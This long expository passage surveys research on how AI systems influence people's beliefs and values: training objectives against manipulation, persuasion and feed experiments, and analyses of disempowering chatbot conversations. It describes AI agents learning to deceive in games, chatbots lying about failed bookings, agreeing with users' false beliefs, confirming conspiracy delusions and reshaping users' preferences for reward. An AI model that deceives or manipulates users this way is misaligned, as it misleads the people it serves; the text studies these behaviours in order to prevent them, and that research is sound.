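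Each of the eight objectives in the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, including those based on natural shifts and on constraints, may fail to prevent unwanted influence or be too cautious to be practical.

### What a system loses when it can't influence anyone

This kind of training can affect learning as well as clicks. In the version of the post example with a good and a poor maths lesson, suppose we treat the pupil's understanding as delicate and hold it fixed at what it would be after the poor lesson. The good lesson then scores 0.42 and the poor one 0.46, so training would lead the tutoring program to give the poor lesson.

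*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested this limitation in two small games between artificial agents. In the first, a defender is strong 90% of the time, and an attacker wants to attack only if the defender is weak. The attacker can't see the defender's strength but can see whether it retreats or holds its ground. The defender gets 2 points if it isn't attacked. It also gets 1 point for holding its ground when strong or retreating when weak.

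An ordinary defender learns to hold its ground every time, which deceives the attacker when the defender is weak. This earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 on average. The path-specific version cuts the link from the defender's action to the attacker's decision during training. The defender then learns to choose only the action that suits it, so it retreats when weak and gets attacked. This honest policy earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 on average, about 3% less.

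In the second game, one agent knows a number and the other has to bet on it. The first agent usually earns a reward when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can earn more by misleading the other about the number. It can earn a reward only by influencing the bet. When that influence is removed from training, every policy is equally good, so the first agent learns nothing, not even to report the number honestly.

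Sahbane and colleagues propose shielding as an alternative. During training, a program checks each improved policy for deception, using the definition based on intention and false belief, and rejects it if it deceives in any situation. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games because it forbids deception but allows other kinds of influence. However, it needs a safe policy to start from, a full causal model of the game, and a check of every possible situation. Checking every situation is easy with three numbers but probably impractical with a chatbot's users, unless someone finds a good way to check only a sample.

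### Language models

A search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that tested any of these three methods on a language model: predicted approval from a model of the original user, path-specific objectives, or penalties on preference shifts. In the nearest experiment, which is older, Williams and colleagues tried safety data and filters on their chatbots. They didn't test the approaches of Farquhar and Carroll, and they write that it is unclear whether those approaches would be enough without unrealistic assumptions.

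Their results suggest a reason to change the reward and not just the data. They tried four kinds of filter, including one that graded harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. None was clearly the best. In the therapy and politics scenarios, the filters caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through, and the simulated users kept rewarding it for the same things.

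Shapira and colleagues propose a more closely related correction to the reward. They look for the policy that agrees with users' mistaken beliefs no more often than the original model did, but otherwise stays as close as possible to the ordinary trained policy. They show that a penalty on agreement produces it. In the earlier example, a penalty of 1 point would reduce the rate of agreement with false claims from 54% back to 30%. The penalty limits what the model says regardless of the effect on the reader, so it doesn't require a model of the reader's mind. It also does nothing about the 30% of false claims that the original model already agreed with.

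A path-specific objective for a chatbot would have to go further and separate a reply's effect on the user's beliefs from its other effects. In the failed booking example, with an honest error message as the default reply, the score for lying would be the rating that users would give to the message "your booking went through" if they still believed that it hadn't. That rating would presumably be low, so the chatbot would no longer gain by lying. But a reply that corrected a user's mistake about a drug dose would lose its reward in the same way if the default left the mistake in place. Designers would have to decide which beliefs are delicate, then predict how people would rate a reply while in a state of mind that reading it rules out. They would also need experiments on people to learn how much a chatbot changes people's beliefs when it has nothing to gain from doing so.

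## How is influence on real people measured?

The most reliable way to measure how much a system changes people is to randomly assign who encounters it. Researchers who can't do that have to rely on logs of what people did or on what people happen to tell a chatbot. Logs can be badly misleading, as the log of the 140 users showed.

### What a randomised experiment needs

Suppose the recommender's operator tosses a coin for each user, showing a political post for heads and an apolitical one for tails. The coin toss doesn't depend on temperament, so both groups get roughly the same number of hot-tempered users. The difference in the percentage of agitated users between the two groups therefore estimates the average effect, which is 50 percentage points in the post example. With 1,000 users in each group, the estimate will be within 4 points of the true effect about 95% of the time.

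Detecting small effects requires much larger groups. If the milder post agitates 21% of users instead of 20%, the operator would need about 26,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial with a few hundred participants would almost certainly miss it.

The experiment also needs a control group, because surveying people before and after they use a system can't separate the system's effect from the effects of everything else that happened to them in the meantime.

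The groups must not affect each other either. Suppose users who see political posts pick arguments with friends in the other group, raising agitation in that group from 20% to 30%. The estimated effect falls from 50 points to 40, even though the posts now agitate more people. Researchers can reduce this spillover by randomly assigning whole towns or schools instead of individuals, but they then have fewer independent comparisons.

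Researchers also need an outcome measure that captures what they want to know. Clicks on angry posts, for example, may be a poor measure of anger. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for judging whether AI systems meet ethical principles. Only about a quarter assessed how users interact with a system's output. Most assessed only the model or its output, which can't establish how the output affected readers.

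Finally, researchers have to survey people again later, and some drop out. If half of all agitated users quit the site before the follow-up survey, the political group shrinks from 100 people to 65, of whom 35 are agitated (54%). The apolitical group shrinks to 90, of whom 10 are agitated (11%). The estimate is now 43 points, even if nobody's mood has changed since the first survey.

### Experiments on persuasion and feeds

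The largest experiments so far concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a control group. The models moved attitudes by about 9 points on average, and by about 16 when the researchers combined the methods that worked best. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and choosing a better prompt by up to 27%. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the participant mattered less.

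The team questioned some participants again a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a single conversation remained.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), uses a human baseline. It reports that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A donation is better evidence than a rating, since people may move a slider to be polite but are less likely to donate for that reason. However, the conversations took place in text. Canvassers usually work on doorsteps or by phone, where tone of voice or a friendly face helps them, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot would beat them there.

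Influence is hard to measure on social media because platforms control the feed. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X as they loaded. For ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, the extension showed some of the 1,256 participants more posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and others fewer. Participants' feelings towards the other party became colder with more such posts and warmer with fewer, in each case by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale.

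The experiment's baseline was X's usual feed, so it measures the effect of changing one kind of content, not the effect of X's algorithm compared with a chronological feed or no feed. Few of X's users took part, so spillover was probably small, but the experiment can't show what would happen if X reordered everyone's feed. In that case, people would also encounter friends and politicians whose feeds had changed.

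### What the control group holds constant

If one group talks to an AI and the other does nothing, the difference between them includes the effect of believing that an AI is involved. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, isolated that effect with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants saw two boxes. Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. They could take both boxes or only Box B. The experimenters told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, though no algorithm had, and that Box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take it alone. Their choice could not change the contents, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more.

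In the first experiment, 41 of 100 people gave up the certain dollar and took only Box B. When the experimenters instead said that a random wheel had decided the contents, 26 of 100 did so. The average effect is 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 28. In a second experiment with 601 people, the effect was nearly twice as large. With the AI, 45% or 42% took only Box B, depending on whether they had first chatted with it, compared with 15% with a random device.

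Naito and Shirado combine the two experiments into an odds ratio of 3.39, which makes the effect look larger than it is. In the first experiment, people were about 1.6 times as likely to give up the dollar if they believed an AI had predicted their choice. Tian and Pearl's bounds imply that between 15% and 41% of participants would give up the dollar with that belief but keep it without.

In a third experiment, 303 people considered imaginary situations with the same structure, such as a job interview. They made the equivalent of the one-box choice in 10.6% of cases with no prediction, 26.7% with an AI prediction and 36.6% with a prediction from a human expert. The AI prediction therefore raised the rate by 16 percentage points compared with no prediction and lowered it by 10 compared with the expert's prediction.

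These results complicate any experiment that compares an AI with no intervention, because part of a chatbot's measured effect may come from its reputation rather than from what it wrote. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers could show two groups different messages under the same label.

### Belief shift

A randomised experiment can still lack a control group that sees no AI answer. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, 304 people judged factual claims and opinions, read an AI's answer and then judged again. The researchers varied how detailed and how confident the answer was, but every participant saw an answer every time.

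Participants placed a slider between 0 and 100, and the midpoint was unavailable, so they had to take a side. Subtracting 50 gives a belief x between −50 and 50, whose sign is the person's stance and whose size is their conviction. Let x_i be the belief before the answer, x_p the belief after it, and a the AI's stance, which is 1 if it supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. The two measures are:

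- belief switch, which is 1 if x_i and x_p have opposite signs and 0 otherwise
- belief shift, which is a · (x_p − x_i)

Someone who goes from 30 to 10 after reading an opposing answer has a shift of −1 × (10 − 30) = 20 and no switch. A study that recorded only their final verdict would find no influence.

The average shift was 15.4 points for factual claims and 10.9 for opinions. All participants saw an answer, so part of each shift may come from people changing their minds anyway when asked the same question twice. For opinions, this effect can be removed because the program made the AI agree with the participant half the time and disagree half the time, regardless of what they believed.

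Suppose participants who start at 30 would drop to 26 on reflection, even without reading an answer, and that a supporting answer adds 11 points while an opposing one subtracts 11. They then end at 37 or 15, which gives shifts of 7 and 15. The average shift is 11, the same as the effect of the answer, because the 4-point drop from reflection reduces one shift by as much as it increases the other. The opinion figure of 10.9 is therefore half the average effect of reading a supporting answer instead of an opposing one, and the full effect is about 22 points on the 100-point scale.

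The same argument fails for factual claims because the AI always gave the correct answer. Participants who would have moved towards the truth just by reconsidering therefore show a positive shift that the AI did not cause.

Compared with a hesitant tone, a neutral tone increased both shifts and switches. A very confident tone increased the average shift but not the chance of a switch. These comparisons are randomised, so they are firm evidence about the effect of style, but weaker evidence about lasting belief. Participants answered again immediately, with their earlier answer marked on the slider and instructions to reconsider it in light of what the AI had written. Some may have moved the slider because the task seemed to call for it.

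Participants moved away from the AI's position in 19.3% of trials. When Wu and colleagues instead measured movement from the position participants thought the AI had taken, the figure fell to 12.2%. So more than a third of the apparent resistance came from participants who had misread the AI's answer.

Participants also rated how much each answer had influenced them. Among answers with little detail, a very confident tone raised this rating by 6.0 points over a hesitant one, and a neutral tone raised it by 3.5. But the neutral tone increased the actual shift in belief more, by 5.8 points compared with 3.4 for the very confident tone. People's own sense of what influenced them is therefore unreliable, at least for differences of this size.

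### How much could a platform change?

In a fourth experiment by Naito and Shirado, 201 people chose boxes in five rounds and learned after each round what the AI had "predicted". It always predicted that some people would take both boxes and that others would take only Box B. The overall accuracy of these fixed predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, mainly because people in the first group increasingly took both boxes.

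Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the thing it predicts. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, build on this idea to define how much a platform could change its users. For a platform with N users,

P = sup_f (1/N) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

In this formula, f is an action the platform could take, z(u) is user u's current outcome, z_f(u) is the outcome that user would have if the platform did f, and dist is a chosen measure of distance. The formula gives the average change per user under the available action that would change users most.

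In the post example, suppose the recommender now shows everyone apolitical posts and could switch everyone to political ones. The distance is 1 if a user's mood would change and 0 if it wouldn't. In the first model of Ana, the switch agitates 50% of users and leaves the rest unchanged, so performative power over agitation is 0.5. In the second model, it agitates 70% and calms 20%, so performative power is 0.9. Both models fit the same experiment, so we can conclude from the data only that performative power is between 0.5 and 0.9. The average effect is the lower end of that range.

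Performative power also depends on what the platform does now. If the recommender already picks each user's post by coin toss, switching everyone to political posts makes no difference to the half who would have seen one anyway. In the first model, performative power drops to 0.25, although the posts and the users are the same.

Performative power, like channel capacity, is a measure of potential influence, so a platform may have a great deal of it and never use it. Hardt and colleagues proposed it for studying competition, where the usual signs of market power, such as high prices, are of little use to regulators when a service is free.

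Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) applied the definition to online search in *An Engine Not a Camera*. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, for instance swapping the first two, without help from the search company. The researchers compared tens of thousands of clicks across arrangements to estimate how much traffic a search engine can redirect by changing its ranking. The estimate is a lower bound because a search engine could make larger changes than the extension did. The study tracked only clicks, so it didn't measure what people believed after reading the page.

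### What users tell a chatbot

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and some would be unethical, such as randomly assigning people in a crisis to a chatbot that confirms their delusions. In those cases, researchers have to study conversations that took place outside an experiment.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer site of the AI company Anthropic. They looked for what they call disempowerment, where a conversation leads someone to believe something false, judge by values that aren't their own or act against their values. Language models did the reading, in three steps:

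1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. About 110,000 remained.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining conversations from "none" to "severe" for each type of disempowerment. The rating concerned potential, meaning whether the conversation could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions.
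3. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the larger model looked for signs that the distortion had really happened.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In typical cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were the target of a conspiracy. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

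The third step comes closest to measuring influence. An action counts as distorted only if the transcript shows that the user did something specific because of the AI, and that they regret it or recognise that it didn't reflect their own judgement. The user must link the action to the AI themselves. For example, someone who writes that they sent the email Claude drafted and that it backfired meets the rule, but someone who mentions a terrible decision last week without linking it to Claude does not. Actions taken before the conversation don't count either.

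The rule for beliefs is looser. The user must express real conviction about something false in connection with the conversation, but needn't regret it or explicitly credit the AI. A false belief the user already held can count if the conversation strengthened it.

By these rules, 0.018% of conversations (roughly 270) contained a distorted action and 0.048% (roughly 720) contained a distorted belief. The team found no distorted value judgements.

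With numbers this small, a few mistakes by the classifier could matter a lot. On 50 conversations, the model's severity rating matched a human's exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. For the third step, the team checked only a handful of positive examples. They reason that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones. That is fair, but it doesn't rule out a low rate of false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged just 1% of the 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted action, about 130 of the 270 cases would be false.

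### Why this doesn't identify an effect

Even with a perfect classifier, these rates would not be causal effects. A user who regrets sending Claude's message is in effect claiming that they would have acted differently without Claude, which is a claim about the probability of necessity in their own case. They may be right, or they might have started the quarrel anyway, perhaps with a harsher message. The transcript can't show which is true because it contains only the conversation that took place.

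Sharma and colleagues think their rates are probably a lower bound on how often distortion happens, because people who regret something seldom return to tell the chatbot, and people who are still deceived don't yet feel regret. This is a good reason to expect missed cases, but mistaken blame and false alarms raise the reported rate, so the true rate could still be lower.

The count also leaves out beneficial changes. Suppose Claude had persuaded 2,000 users to give up false beliefs in the same week. The study would still report 720 distorted beliefs, while a randomised experiment might find that Claude's users held fewer false beliefs on average than a control group. Both results would be correct, because the study counts distortions and the experiment measures a net difference.

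Confounding is also a problem here. Conversations with vulnerable users had more potential for distortion and more signs that it had occurred. But people in a crisis may be more likely both to seek certainty from a chatbot and to make decisions they regret, just as hot-tempered users were more likely both to see political posts and to be agitated.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Disempowerment potential rose over the period, especially from around June 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the increase was gradual. They don't attribute the rise to any model, and they list other possible causes, including a change in who gives ratings and a growing willingness to confide in a chatbot.

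The ratings give some evidence about whether training rewards this kind of influence. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users came to believe something false. Conversations in which users took actions they regretted got a lower share. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

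The team made part of that comparison in a separate test. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts and used a preference model to select the highest-scoring one. A preference model predicts which replies people will prefer, and developers use it as a reward in training. Selecting from more replies, which amounts to stronger optimisation, did not change the share of disempowering replies much. This weakens the case that the company's training rewards such replies, although the preference model also did little to discourage them.

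### From answers and clicks to cognitive states

The designs estimate different quantities:

| Design | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation or control group | Average effect on stated attitudes, immediately and after a month |
| Reordered feed or usual feed | Average effect of one kind of content on stated feelings |
| AI prediction or random device (Naito and Shirado) | Average effect of a description on choices, and bounds on the share of people it changed |
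| Belief shift for opinions (Wu and colleagues) | Half the average effect of a supporting answer, compared with an opposing one |
| Rearranged search results | Lower bound on performative power over clicks |
| Classified conversations (Sharma and colleagues) | Share of conversations with certain features, with no causal quantity |

Carroll and colleagues' test for influence compares how people's cognitive states develop over a whole sequence of steps with and without the system. No experiment observes those states directly. Researchers record a slider position, a donation or a click, and have to assume a link between that response and the person's cognitive state.

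If the link holds, one reliable difference between randomly assigned groups is enough to show that influence occurred. Finding no difference doesn't show that there was no influence, because the effect may be too small to detect in the sample, may cancel out across people, or may appear only after the last survey.

People's answers can change without their beliefs changing. Suppose talking to a friendly chatbot only makes people more agreeable when they answer questions about it. A perfectly randomised experiment would find a real effect, but only on their answers. Researchers can check for this by asking in a different setting, having someone else ask, or measuring something costly, such as a donation.

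None of these experiments on people measures an instrumental control incentive. To estimate one, researchers would have to record moods as well as clicks and assume, as in the post example, that the background factors affecting each are independent.

The biggest gap in measuring influence is tracking it over time. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) sets out three conditions for saying that someone has let an AI form a belief for them. The belief must depend causally on the AI's output, the person must act on it or reason from it, and it must persist and guide them in new situations. In the paper's example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy food, goes to the expensive supermarket it suggests and keeps shopping there. Gradually, other people come to see the newcomer as posh, and the newcomer comes to share that view. Without the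 suggestion, they might have gone to a cheaper supermarket.

A survey straight after the conversation would record a shopping tip but miss the change in how the newcomer sees themselves, partly because nobody would think to ask about it. Guingrich and colleagues also note that a person's belief can depend on an AI even when they feel they reached it alone. Requiring users to attribute their actions to the AI misses these cases, and the paper has no data on how common they are.

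Sharma and colleagues cite two longer randomised trials of sustained interaction with AI, by Kirk and others and by Luettgau and others. Neither trial found a discernible long-term benefit to users' well-being. However, well-being is a different outcome from belief, and someone's opinions may change a great deal without affecting how happy they are.

Simulated users let researchers study long periods quickly, since a program can run for thousands of steps in an afternoon. Much of the evidence on training in earlier sections came from them. But they can respond only in the ways their designers, or the models behind them, make possible. A simulated user programmed to maximise its earnings would take both of Naito and Shirado's boxes every time, whether the experimenters mentioned an AI or a random wheel. An experiment on such users would find no effect, whereas real people showed an effect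 of 15 to 30 points. Running the same short experiment on people and on simulated users would at least show where their responses differ, before anyone relies on the simulation for the years that no experiment has covered.

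## Can a causal measure tell acceptable influence from unacceptable?

An experiment might find that a tutoring program and a propaganda bot each moved people's beliefs by 10 points. Teaching is meant to change beliefs, and a therapy chatbot that didn't change how its users think would have failed them. Carroll and colleagues note that in education and therapy, beneficial influence may be the main reason to have the AI system. A rule against all influence would ban these products along with the propaganda bot, so we need a way to tell them apart.

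### Two stories with the same numbers

One might hope to find the difference in the model itself. Carroll and colleagues compare Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Her rewards are the same as Bob's:

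| Who is judging | System does nothing | System acts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob or tired Diana | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob or energised Diana | −100 | 100 |

Each row again applies to every step. When Diana is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she will be tired and won't want it.

Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. A rule based only on states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards can't do both, because these are identical in the two cases.

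This assumes that both judgements are right. Carroll and colleagues admit that the nudge may be paternalistic, since Diana may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone.

A natural objection is that the model leaves out two important facts: whether people's beliefs are accurate and whether they consented beforehand. Many conspiracy theories are false, and Diana presumably installed the trainer herself, so including these facts would make the two cases look different. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete model, but they doubt that anyone could include every relevant fact in practice.

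Given the reply, the argument proves only that this kind of model can't separate the cases, and a different causal model might be able to. But someone still has to decide that accuracy and consent matter, because that can't be derived from the mathematics.

### When a person's possible selves disagree

Carroll and colleagues call cases like these normatively ambiguous. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π if the person in cognitive state θ scores every step. A setting is normatively ambiguous (Definition 3) if no single policy maximises EU_θ for every cognitive state the person could reach.

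Bob's case is ambiguous because natural Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, while influenced Bob always does.

A setting can be unambiguous without being good. If Bob had already become a conspiracy theorist and could never change back, he would have only one reachable cognitive state. There would be no disagreement, and the best policy would be to show him conspiracy theories forever.

### Choosing a judge

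Real-time, final, initial and myopic reward each settle ambiguous cases using the person's own standards at some point in the interaction. Carroll and colleagues consider four alternatives.

**Natural shifts reward** uses the standards the person would have had at each step without the system. It maximises

E[ Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ].

If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, he would return to his natural state after one step without the system. Influenced Bob therefore scores the first step and natural Bob scores the rest, so the best policy is to show him one conspiracy theory and then stop. Under initial reward, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely.

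But people's natural standards can also favor bad outcomes. Without his assistant, Derek would keep longing to be a poet, so the objective scores every step by the standards of the Derek who still has that longing, and the assistant turns him into a poet who hates his life. Under this objective, the assistant also forgoes helping people develop better standards than they would have reached alone.

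**Constrained real-time reward** lets people judge each step as they are at the time, but forbids influence:

maximise E[ Σ_t R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ] subject to P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop).

In most of the paper's examples, the best policy under this constraint is to do nothing. If beliefs are part of the cognitive state, a tutor that teaches anything violates the constraint. The constraint can also be too weak, because it compares distributions. The recommender that showed political posts to a random fifth of users would satisfy the constraint, although it changed the mood of 16% of them.

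**Privileged reward** uses the reward function of one chosen cognitive state, θ*, and maximises E[ Σ_t R_{θ*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]. If we choose Bob's natural state and Diana's energised state, the system leaves Bob alone and nudges Diana, but only because we decided in advance which version of each person to trust.

The privileged state can also be one that nobody reaches. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI should serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can ask these hypothetical people for feedback. Following even a carefully chosen judge can produce a person who disagrees with it, as Derek's longing self does.

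### Giving every version a veto

The fourth alternative, ParetoUD, avoids choosing a judge. It has two requirements. A policy is unambiguously desirable (Definition 9) if every version of the person finds it at least as good as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ.

ParetoUD then selects a passing policy that is Pareto efficient (Definition 10), meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good for every version and better for at least one.

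Over H steps, inaction gives natural Bob a total of 10H. If the system shows him conspiracy theories in k of those steps, he gets 10(H − k) − 100k = 10H − 110k, which is lower for any k above zero. Even a policy with a one-in-a-thousand chance of showing him a single conspiracy theory fails, however much influenced Bob would enjoy it, so only inaction passes. The same calculation rules out influencing Diana, so she stays on the couch.

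Influenced Bob loses 100 at every step under inaction, but he can't veto it because inaction is the baseline that other policies have to beat. Suppose the baseline were instead an existing recommender that always shows conspiracy theories. Influenced Bob would then get 100H from the baseline, and only a policy that kept showing them at every step would match it. In cases like Bob's, ParetoUD protects whichever policy we choose as the baseline.

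ParetoUD does sometimes allow influence. In another of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system can persuade them to do either. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, so the case is ambiguous. But every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is worst, so inaction is no longer efficient. ParetoUD allows either career but doesn't determine which. Carroll and colleagues suggest that voting rules might help divide the gains fairly among a person's possible selves.

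Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. Inaction does always satisfy the first requirement, but not always the second, as Taylor's case shows. They also expect ParetoUD to recommend inaction often in real settings. That seems right, because someone who uses an assistant for years could develop in many ways, and each possible version of them has a veto.

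ParetoUD can also be too permissive. Charlie always drinks one unit of water less than he aims for, so he aims for two units a day and drinks one. A system can make him anxious about dehydration, so he aims for three and drinks two. Carroll and colleagues list this as an optimal policy under ParetoUD. Charlie originally rated his situation −1, while the anxious Charlie rates his −5. The extra anxiety doesn't count against the policy because each version of Charlie compares the two amounts of water at his own fixed level of anxiety.

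The table compares all eight objectives. Its third column shows the best policy over many steps if Bob starts in his natural state or Diana starts tired.

| Objective | Who scores each step | Bob and Diana | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Act on both | Changes people into more generous raters |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Act on both | Ignores objections from before the change |
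| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave both alone | Locks in old standards, or makes the later person miserable |
| Myopic reward | The person now, counting only this step | Leave both alone | Shows clickbait because the later cost doesn't count |
| Natural shifts reward | The person they would have been without the system | Leave both alone | Can't improve on how people would develop anyway, and can still harm them |
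| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, with influence forbidden | Leave both alone | Rules out teaching and therapy |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version | Depends on the choice | Someone has to make the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each with a veto | Leave both alone | Often allows only inaction |

Only privileged reward can treat Bob and Diana differently, and only if someone picks a different kind of judge for each. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off between being very cautious and making difficult value judgements about which influence is acceptable. Other researchers have proposed adding information that these objectives leave out.

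### Judging how the change came about

Nora Ammann's series of posts, *The Value Change Problem*, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement would rule out reward lock-in, for example. Whether a change is legitimate depends on how it came about, not on which values the person ends up with.

Ammann illustrates this with two people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully and going to concerts until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love the music. They end up with the same taste, but only Elsa's change seems objectionable. Ammann suggests that the key difference is how far people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

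A third person, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender shows them many videos about it. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't seek out jazz either, and the feed may have exploited a compulsive habit. Ammann considers this influence partly legitimate and partly not.

A user's ability to stop the system is a causal property, so researchers could test it by having a user ask the system to stop and seeing whether it does. The policy that is best for Bob under real-time reward would fail this test, because if he returned to his natural state by chance and objected, the system would convert him again, provided at least three steps remained. A system that showed him the same content only when he asked would pass. Diana's trainer would fail if it ignored her when she told it to stop.

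But the ability to stop doesn't help people who no longer want to. Influenced Bob would never ask the system to stop, and after a year in the cult, Elsa might not want to leave. The test can also reject good changes. Someone who enters a strict rehabilitation programme may benefit because they can't easily leave halfway through. Ammann accepts that this standard would sometimes block changes people would welcome, but thinks giving it up would risk much worse outcomes.

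### Preferences about being changed

Diana's rewards describe how she feels about a nudge, but not how she feels about becoming a person who works out. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a richer model could include meta-preferences, by letting reward functions score changes from one reward function to another. Tired Diana might hate nudges but want to become more active, while natural Bob might hate the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist. With these preferences included, the two cases would no longer be mathematically identical.

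The outcome depends on how the objective uses this information. Suppose natural Bob assigns −1,000 to being converted, and we add this to the real-time reward. Converting him now earns 100H − 1,200 over H steps, compared with 10H for doing nothing, so the system converts him if it plans at least 14 steps ahead, instead of 3. If his objection instead works as a veto, the system can't convert him, however far ahead it plans.

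A veto raises the question of whether people can withdraw it. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. If the assistant treats her first request as binding, she can't change her mind, but if it doesn't, the request won't protect her from the temptation she foresaw.

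The assistant might also have caused Alice to change her mind. If its reward depends on her future satisfaction, it could gain by soothing her worries about her health until she gives up. We could let her withdraw her request only if she would also have done so without the assistant's influence. This rule is sensible, but applying it requires answering a counterfactual question about one person, and experiments can usually only bound the answer.

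### Harm compared with a default

Perhaps influence is unacceptable when it leaves people worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a common philosophical view that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. For an action a, a context x and an outcome y, they define the harm as

h(a, x, y) = Σ_{y*} P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

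where ā is a default action and U is the person's utility. We work out how the same person would have fared under the default, and count only the outcomes in which they would have done better. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. The average effect of an action on utility equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm.

In the main example from Richens and colleagues, half of the patients with a disease die without treatment. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but half of the people the second treatment kills would have survived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. The first treatment kills nobody and has an expected harm of 0. To make a system avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λh from its utility, where h is the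 harm and λ sets how much it counts. With λ = 1, the first treatment scores 0.8 and the second scores 0.7.

This definition distinguishes the two models of Ana, even though they have the same average effect. Suppose being calm is worth 1, being agitated is worth 0, and the apolitical post is the default. In the first model, the political post does 0.5 units of harm and no good. In the second, it does 0.7 units of harm and 0.2 of good. But we still couldn't determine which model is right from an experiment on posts and moods, or distinguish the two treatments from a trial that measured only survival.

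The definition doesn't settle Bob's case, because it takes the person's utility function as given. Suppose the system shows him one conspiracy theory, with inaction as the default. This does 110 units of harm and no good by natural Bob's standards, but 200 units of good and no harm by influenced Bob's. The same is true of Diana. The definition works better for outcomes that every version of a person cares about, such as survival or the loss of their savings.

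Beckers, Chockler and Halpern define harm using a default utility instead of a default action in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than this default when an alternative action would have led to a better outcome.

The two approaches can disagree. Suppose a tutor raises a pupil's mark from 50 to 60, but a better lesson would have raised it to 70. If the better lesson is the default action, the tutor did 10 units of harm. If the default utility is 50, the tutor did no harm but could have done more good. This distinction is useful for judging teaching, but it doesn't help with Bob, because with a default utility of 0 the system harms him by natural Bob's standards but not by influenced Bob's.

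### Guiding how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran propose treating alignment as the task of guiding how people's preferences change. Their model tracks people's beliefs separately from their preferences, and separates what the system does from how designers have it present information. The system tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, subject to five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it must not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
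- **Reflective endorsement:** the person must not regret the outcome too much at the end.
- **Bounded influence:** it must not change their preferences too much or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it must not make their factual beliefs less accurate.
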